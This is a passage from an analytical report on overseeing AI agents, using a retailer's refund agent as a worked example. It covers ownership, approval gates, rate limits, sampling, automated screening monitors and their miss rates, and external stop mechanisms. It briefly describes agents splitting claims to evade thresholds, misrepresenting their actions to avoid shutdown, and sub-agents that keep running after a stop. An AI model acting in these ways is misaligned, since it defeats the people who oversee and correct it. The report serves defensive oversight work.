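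Such a monitor could give the head of refunds a useful warning that a failure is likely, but it would not establish who caused the failure. In their web-browsing example, Hu and colleagues attributed a misdirected search to the developer of the agent's search skill. They based this on their own interpretation of the trace, not on anything the monitor measured.

Kurtz and Krawiecka propose a programme closer to ordinary administration, which companies would introduce in four phases. It combines registries, owners, short-lived credentials and tamper-evident logs. They acknowledge that nobody has tested it by following organisations over time. It is therefore unknown whether companies that adopted it would give customers better answers.

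### Auditability without accountability

An organisation might keep every record in the kettle example and still have nobody who can answer for the result. Heilbrunn (2026) argues in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* that this is becoming normal. When a company uses AI to choose job applicants, a data scientist can explain the model, the personnel department can explain the variables, and a compliance officer can confirm that everyone followed the procedure, but none of them can account for the decision as a whole.

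Heilbrunn's first reason, drawn from the philosopher Günther Anders, is that people can now build systems whose effects exceed what any of them can understand. His second, drawn from Hannah Arendt's account of bureaucracy, is that people stop judging what they do and attend to whether they have followed procedure. In his example, a manager identifies an employee as underperforming on a system's recommendation and, when challenged, defends the decision by pointing to the system's indicators.

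Heilbrunn is right that good records are not enough, since an agent with excellent logs may still have no owner. He also makes a stronger claim, that better auditing makes responsible people harder to identify. This could happen if every department used its own good records as a defence. But he supports this claim with illustrative scenarios, and Robodebt is evidence against it, since officials there avoided scrutiny partly by withholding documents from the Ombudsman.

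Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Despite the apparent disagreement, this is compatible with Heilbrunn's position if auditability is necessary but not sufficient. The deeper difference is over what "accountability" means. For Nian and colleagues, a system is accountable once an auditor can determine whether it complied and assign responsibility, possibly to a piece of software. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to Bovens. It requires identifiable actors, ways to question them and possible consequences, with records supporting these.

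### What an owner needs

The natural reply to Heilbrunn is to appoint an owner who can answer for the whole decision. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a nominal approver can create an illusion of accountability, and says the person needs enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene.

Authority is the easiest of these to test. The retailer can ask whether the head of refunds could pause the agent tonight without anyone's permission. If a pause needs approval from a finance director whose bonus depends on lower refund costs, that director should have to answer for any delay too.

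Heilbrunn's objection is most serious when applied to knowledge, because no owner can explain exactly how a model weighed a photograph. But a manager of human clerks never had to explain exactly how they reached their decisions. The manager had to know the policy, the error rate and customers' complaints, and could be blamed for not finding out. The head of refunds can learn the same things about the agent from test results and samples of its refusals. This knowledge is less reliable than it would be for clerks, since an agent with an email account may do something no test covered.

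An agent's owner often needs someone more senior to approve resources. If the head of refunds asks for more reviewers or a slower agent and the board refuses, the board has made the most important decision. The retailer should keep the request and the refusal with its other records. Without these records, an investigator would find only that the head of refunds owned the agent, and the owner would become another moral crumple zone.

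An owner who has all of this is accountable in Bovens's sense, provided the board asks questions and is prepared to act on the answers.

### How many agents one person can own

There seems to be no research on how many agents one person can properly own. The closest figures are for machine identities, which include agents but also ordinary automated accounts and access keys. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite estimates from about 17 to 144 machine identities per human identity, several of them from companies that sell identity security.

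At the top of that range, a company with 500 employees would have 72,000 machine identities. If 50 managers divided them equally and each spent ten hours a week reviewing them, every identity would get 25 seconds a week. Kurtz and Krawiecka want owners to certify their identities periodically, but at that pace certification would be as meaningless as a 12-second check of a refund claim.

This exaggerates the problem, because most of these identities are simple and rarely need attention. A more useful estimate starts from the work that each agent creates:

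agents per owner = hours available ÷ hours each agent needs

Suppose the head of refunds has ten hours a week to oversee agents, and spends four on each refund agent, reading samples of refusals, following up complaints and checking the vendor's changes. The head of refunds could own two such agents. An agent that books meeting rooms might take only ten minutes a week, so the same person could own 60 of those instead. Identical copies of an agent add little to the owner's work, although each needs its own identity in the log.

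These limits are set on the assumption that nothing goes wrong. Sorting out 12,000 wrongful refusals could take all the owner's time for weeks, while their other agents kept running. The delegate Canada requires for absences would be just as useful then, but only if they didn't already own 60 agents themselves.

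## Controls that match decisions to the capacity for review

No owner can check 6,000 refund decisions an hour, and the retailer's 20 staff can check only 400. The retailer therefore has to send fewer decisions to people, slow the agent down, or limit the harm an unchecked decision can do.

### Approval gates by risk

The usual proposal is to require approval only for the riskier decisions. The June draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) suggests human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a value that each firm chooses.

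Suppose the retailer requires approval for claims over £200, and 5 percent of claims are that large. Staff then receive 6,000 × 0.05 = 300 claims an hour, which is 75 percent of their capacity, so customers rarely wait long. If the share rose above 5.3 percent, the load would pass 80 percent of capacity, and above 6.7 percent the queue would keep growing.

This gate protects the retailer's money better than it protects customers. If claims over £200 average £400, and all claims average £40, the gate covers half the money at stake. But if the agent is equally likely to get any claim wrong, the gate covers only 3 of its 60 wrong decisions an hour, and the kettle claim gets no review. The retailer could add other triggers, such as a weak photograph match. IMDA recommends requiring approval both for high-stakes actions and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice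 as long as the median.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a more systematic way to judge risk, scoring an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve features, including its autonomy, how far harm could spread and whether people can undo its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, because an average could hide it (eleven 1s and one 3 average only 1.17). The refund agent would score 3 for its power to carry out transactions, however small each refund is, so an agent that issues £5 vouchers could end up in the same tier as one that moves millions. The method also rates whole agents rather than individual claims, so the retailer would still have to decide which claims need approval.

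The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that a system's designers or operators should decide when the agent needs approval, rather than leaving that decision to the agent. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to build approvals into the decision logic so that agents cannot bypass them. At the retailer, this could mean that the payment system rejects any refund over £200 without a recorded approval. An instruction to ask first would work only if the agent followed it. IMDA also recommends blocking actions by default when no reviewer is available.

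Any threshold gives people a reason to split transactions. A customer with £450 of broken crockery can submit three claims for £150. The agent might also split a claim if its instructions reward settling claims quickly, since three partial refunds would avoid the wait. Banks have long faced this problem. US banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, and Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report.

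The retailer can apply its threshold to each customer's total over 30 days, which would catch the crockery claims unless the customer used several accounts. But staff would then have more claims to review. If the share needing approval rose from 5 to 7 percent, they would receive 420 claims an hour and could no longer keep up.

### Rate limits

When a gate sends staff too many claims, the retailer can slow the agent down:

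maximum decisions per hour = review capacity × target load ÷ share needing approval

If 10 percent of claims need approval and the retailer wants to keep the review load at 80 percent of its capacity of 400 claims an hour, the agent may decide at most 400 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 3,200 claims an hour. This limit has to cover all copies of the agent together, because if each copy had its own limit, the total could grow with every new copy.

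*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Australia's industry department commissioned, recommends almost exactly this. An organisation would set a maximum sustainable workload per reviewer for each level of risk. If the workload exceeded that maximum, the system would have to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This is closer to a workload limit than anything in the regulators' guidance, but the report does not commit the Australian government to any policy.

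The Government of Canada and the Five Eyes agencies also recommend rate limits, mainly to prevent misuse and disrupt attacks. A limit chosen for that purpose could allow far more decisions than reviewers can check. For example, a cap of 10,000 claims an hour might stop an attacker from flooding the system but would never slow the refund agent in ordinary use.

A lower rate also reduces the damage from a fault. If 1 percent of decisions were wrong and the fault took two hours to detect, the agent would make 64 wrong decisions at 3,200 an hour, compared with 120 at full speed. However, the lower rate delays decisions. If 6,000 claims arrived every hour for eight hours, the agent would need 15 hours to decide them all, and staff would have to work a second shift to keep up with the approvals.

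The retailer could instead let the 90 percent of claims that need no approval go ahead at full speed and make only the others wait. This would still protect the reviewers from overload, but it would give up most of the reduction in damage.

### Sampling

Staff can also check a random sample of the decisions that took effect without approval. The Financial Stability Board's draft and the Canadian guide both recommend spot checks, but neither gives a number.

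If staff check 300 randomly chosen claims and find no errors, the retailer can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. If the rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 claims would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The whole team could do these checks in 45 minutes.

Rarer errors take much longer to find. If the agent gets one claim in 1,000 wrong, staff must check about 2,995 claims to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. That would take all 20 of them 7.5 hours, during which the agent would make about 45 more errors.

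The retailer can find some errors with fewer checks by sampling only the type of decision where they occur. Suppose the agent refuses a tenth of all claims, and all of its mistakes are wrongful refusals. Then an overall error rate of 0.1 percent means that 1 percent of refusals are wrong, so checking 299 randomly chosen refusals would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. But checking only refusals can't detect payments to dishonest customers.

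These calculations assume that staff recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 90 percent, 300 clean checks put the error rate below about 1.1 percent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known errors among reviewers' cases to measure how many they miss. If the retailer planted 100 wrong decisions and staff caught 80, their true catch rate would probably be between 71 and 87 percent. The Canadian guide suggests that human experts occasionally do the agent's task themselves and compare the results. This is slower, but the experts form their judgement before seeing the agent's answer.

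Staff can review sampled claims during quiet periods because nobody is waiting for the results. They can put a sampled claim aside whenever a claim that needs approval arrives.

### Automated screening

The retailer could use a second system to look for suspicious decisions and send only those to staff, instead of choosing claims at random. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board calls arrangements in which people respond to automated alerts "AI-in-the-loop" and expects them to become more useful as firms deploy more AI.

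Suppose 1 percent of the refund agent's decisions are wrong, and the screen flags 90 percent of the wrong decisions and 2 percent of the good ones. Of 60 wrong decisions an hour, it flags 54 and misses 6. It also flags about 119 of the 5,940 good decisions, so staff receive about 173 flagged decisions an hour, nearly a third of which are wrong.

This is far more efficient than random checks. If staff recognise 90 percent of the errors they see, they stop about 49 wrong decisions an hour using less than half their capacity. They would stop fewer than four by checking 400 random claims.

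The advantage shrinks as the agent improves. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the same screen would send staff about 125 claims an hour, and only 5 would be wrong. Reviewers may well start to dismiss alerts unread if 24 of every 25 are false.

#### How well screens work

The best evidence comes from coding agents. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did, and it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. Anthropic reported that, in real use, the check missed 17 percent of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of harmless ones.

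*Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent evaluation, reported much worse results. Across 253 actions, the screen missed 81.0 percent of those it should have stopped and wrongly flagged 19.8 percent of the others. The tasks made the user's aim clear but deliberately left the permitted scope or acceptable risk ambiguous. Another AI model judged which actions the screen should have stopped, with some human verification.

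Applying these rates to the refund agent shows how much depends on them:

| Source of the error rates | Wrong decisions flagged per hour | Good decisions flagged per hour | Total for staff | Wrong decisions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 54 | 119 | 173 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 50 | 24 | 74 | 10 |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate* | 11 | about 1,180 | about 1,190 | 49 |

At the rates in the last row, the screen would send staff three times as many claims as they can check and miss most of the errors. Neither set of measured rates predicts how a screen would perform on photographs of kettles, so the retailer has to measure that on its own claims, including the ambiguous ones.

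Anthropic has also been cautious about where to use its screen. It made the screen the default for most subscribers in August 2026 but left large organisations on its Enterprise plan to switch it on themselves, according to the website Hyrax. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes Anthropic's warning that the screen is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

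#### Shared blind spots

A screen can have the same blind spots as the agent, just as two copies of the agent can share blind spots. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this "evaluator false consensus". Suppose 30 of the 60 wrong decisions an hour involve blurred photographs that the screen also misjudges. If it still catches 90 percent of the other 30, it flags 27 wrong decisions an hour and misses 33.

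Using a different model for the screen should help, but the two models may still share weaknesses, so the retailer needs to keep sampling the claims that the screen lets through. In this example, the screen would send staff only 146 claims each hour, leaving them time to check 254 others at random. If staff recognised every error they saw, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missed error in a little over two hours.

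Screening also makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a wrongful refusal. The agent's vendor can argue that the screen should have caught it, and the screen's vendor can reply that the retailer set the screen to flag fewer claims. That setting determines how many wrongful refusals the retailer accepts to save staff time, so it needs a named owner as much as the agent does. Under the Financial Stability Board's draft, firms and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring.

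### Reversible actions and delays

No combination of checks will catch every error, so it matters whether the retailer can undo a wrong decision. The Government of Canada tells departments to make an agent's actions reversible where feasible, and otherwise to assess whether the consequences are acceptable. The Digital Transformation Agency's examples of fail-safes include automatic rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier state.

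If the refund agent wrongly refuses a claim, the retailer can reopen it and pay, provided someone notices the mistake, but if the agent pays a dishonest customer, the retailer may never get the money back.

A delay before payment would make that second kind of error reversible for a while, as Railway's 48-hour delay did for deleted data. If all decisions wait before taking effect, the damage from a fault is:

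wrong decisions that take effect = decisions per hour × error rate × (hours to detection − hours of delay)

If the delay is at least as long as the time to detection, no wrong decisions take effect. With an error rate of 1 percent and two hours to detection, a one-hour delay halves the number of wrong decisions that take effect, from 120 to 60, and a two-hour delay prevents them all.

The delay prevents damage only if staff check decisions during it, and it has to be long enough for those checks to work. Staff sampling continuously would probably see an error from a 1 percent fault within 45 minutes, but a 0.1 percent fault could take them a full working day. They might also need to see several errors before they recognised a pattern.

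Delaying refunds by a day would do customers little harm, and UK law generally gives a retailer up to 14 days to pay a refund after agreeing to it. A bank cannot delay approving a card payment in the same way when the customer is waiting at the till.

The Canadian guide suggests measuring the time to pause an agent, the time to fix a problem and the number of cases affected. The retailer could measure the time to fix a problem by creating 50 wrongly refused test claims and timing how long staff take to find them all and reverse the refusals.

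### Stop mechanisms outside the agent

The Government of Canada tells departments to maintain a way to pause and disable an agent from outside the agent. A stop command that the agent must carry out may fail if the agent malfunctions or an attacker has taken it over. The Five Eyes agencies also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. At the retailer, an external stop could cancel the agent's access to the payment system and the order records, which would work whatever the agent did.

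The stop also has to reach any agents the first one started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes sub-agents that keep running unseen after their supervising agent has stopped. It recommends passing the shutdown signal down the chain and giving every agent a time limit, so that any agent the signal misses will still stop eventually.

The refund agent decides 100 claims a minute, so if an employee waits half an hour for permission to stop it, another 3,000 decisions take effect.

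An automatic stop can avoid that wait when a fault is large. If the agent handles 1,000 claims every ten minutes and normally refuses 10 percent, it refuses about 100 in that time. Random variation would almost never push this above 140, so the retailer could have the agent stop automatically at that point. A fault that wrongly refused another 5 percent of all claims would raise the number to about 150 and probably trigger the stop within ten or twenty minutes. A fault that wrongly refused another 1 percent would raise it only to about 110, which is within normal variation, so finding it would still depend on sampling or complaints.

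Managers may hesitate to stop the agent because claims would keep arriving, and the backlog would grow as fast as if staff had to approve every one. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes a more gradual alternative, in which a system hands over to people in steps. The retailer might stop the agent from refusing claims but let it keep paying small ones. Even then, people have to be able to do the work, and IMDA warns that employees may forget how to perform critical tasks once agents have taken them over.

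### Trading halts and order limits

US stock exchanges introduced automatic market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, except late in the trading day.

A much shorter halt helped end the Flash Crash of 2010, when an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover. The pause was too short for anyone to investigate the cause, but it interrupted the automated systems' reactions to one another.

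A badly designed halt can make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a system that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. Critics argued that because the thresholds were so close, the first pause encouraged investors to sell before the market closed for the day.

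Markets also have a precedent for approval gates. US rules require brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and to reject any that exceed preset credit or capital limits. These limits have to block orders automatically, which Knight Capital's account limit did not do.

The comparison with refunds has an important weakness. An exchange can halt trading based on prices, which it knows immediately, but the retailer cannot tell whether a refusal is wrong until someone spends three minutes reviewing it. Refusal rates and complaints are only rough signs of wrong refusals.

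### Autonomy widened in stages

The Canadian guide, IMDA and the Five Eyes agencies all advise organisations to start with limited uses and give an agent more freedom gradually. The retailer could plan the stages so that the approvals always fit its staff:

| Stage | Claims per hour | Share needing approval | Approvals per hour | Unapproved decisions sampled per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 100 percent | 320 | none to sample |
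| 2 | 1,500 | 20 percent | 300 | 100 of 1,200 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 5 percent | 300 | 100 of 5,700 |

The staff's workload hardly changes, but the share of unapproved decisions they sample falls from about 8 percent in the second stage to less than 2 percent in the third. The retailer therefore needs good evidence before each step.

The first stage can supply some of it. In an eight-hour day, staff would check 2,560 claims. If they found 13 errors, the retailer could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below about 0.8 percent, assuming staff recognised every error. The retailer should decide in advance what error rate would justify moving to the next stage, because a manager who has already promised savings may find any result good enough.

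These results apply to later stages only if the agent and the claims stay much the same. A trial in October is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the week after Christmas, and a new model from the vendor may behave differently. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to reduce an agent's autonomy again after failures, and IMDA suggests that a model update may require a full governance review. The retailer could return to the first stage for a day after each update, but at 320 claims an hour it would build up a large backlog unless it kept the old version running alongside.

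Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has tried this approach with coding agents. In October 2025, it gave its own employees two agents, which they could use only on low-risk systems and could not connect to outside tools through a common protocol. It added a third agent in April 2026 and later began preparing to extend access to other government agencies and then to contractors. During the first phase, GovTech found that approval requests were a burden, so it let users choose a sealed-off environment where agents could run some commands without asking. IMDA's account of the project gives no error rates, so it does not show that the phases prevented any harm.

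### Fitting the controls to one team

The retailer's staff may be able to handle each control alone but not all of them together. Suppose the retailer requires staff approval for the largest 5 percent of claims and screens the rest. The approval rule sends staff 300 claims an hour, and the screen sends them about 164 of the remaining 5,700. The total is about 464, but staff can check only 400. The Canadian requirement to plan how much oversight an agent needs, and how to resource it, would help here if the plan added up the work from every control.

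One solution is to raise the threshold so that only 2.5 percent of claims need approval. The gate then sends reviewers 150 claims an hour and the screen sends about 168, for a total of 318. This is just under 80 percent of capacity and leaves time for about 80 random checks an hour. The retailer would be relying more on the screen for claims of moderate size, so it should first measure how well the screen works on them.

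Such limits may give up the speed that was the reason for using an agent, and the loss may be considerable. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted automated screening, users completed about 25 percent more code changes, though the teams that switched may already have been more productive. The Five Eyes agencies nonetheless advise organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency for now.

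Some controls slow decisions much more than others. A gate for 5 percent of claims lets the other 95 percent go ahead immediately, and sampling delays none. The limit of 3,200 claims an hour nearly halves the agent's speed, but the agent still decides eight times as many claims as the 20 staff could by themselves.

The retailer can also remove that limit by hiring more reviewers. If 10 percent of claims need approval and the target load is 80 percent, running the agent at its full speed of 6,000 claims an hour takes 38 reviewers, 18 more than the retailer has. It has little reason to run the agent that fast if deciding another 2,800 claims an hour is not worth 18 salaries.
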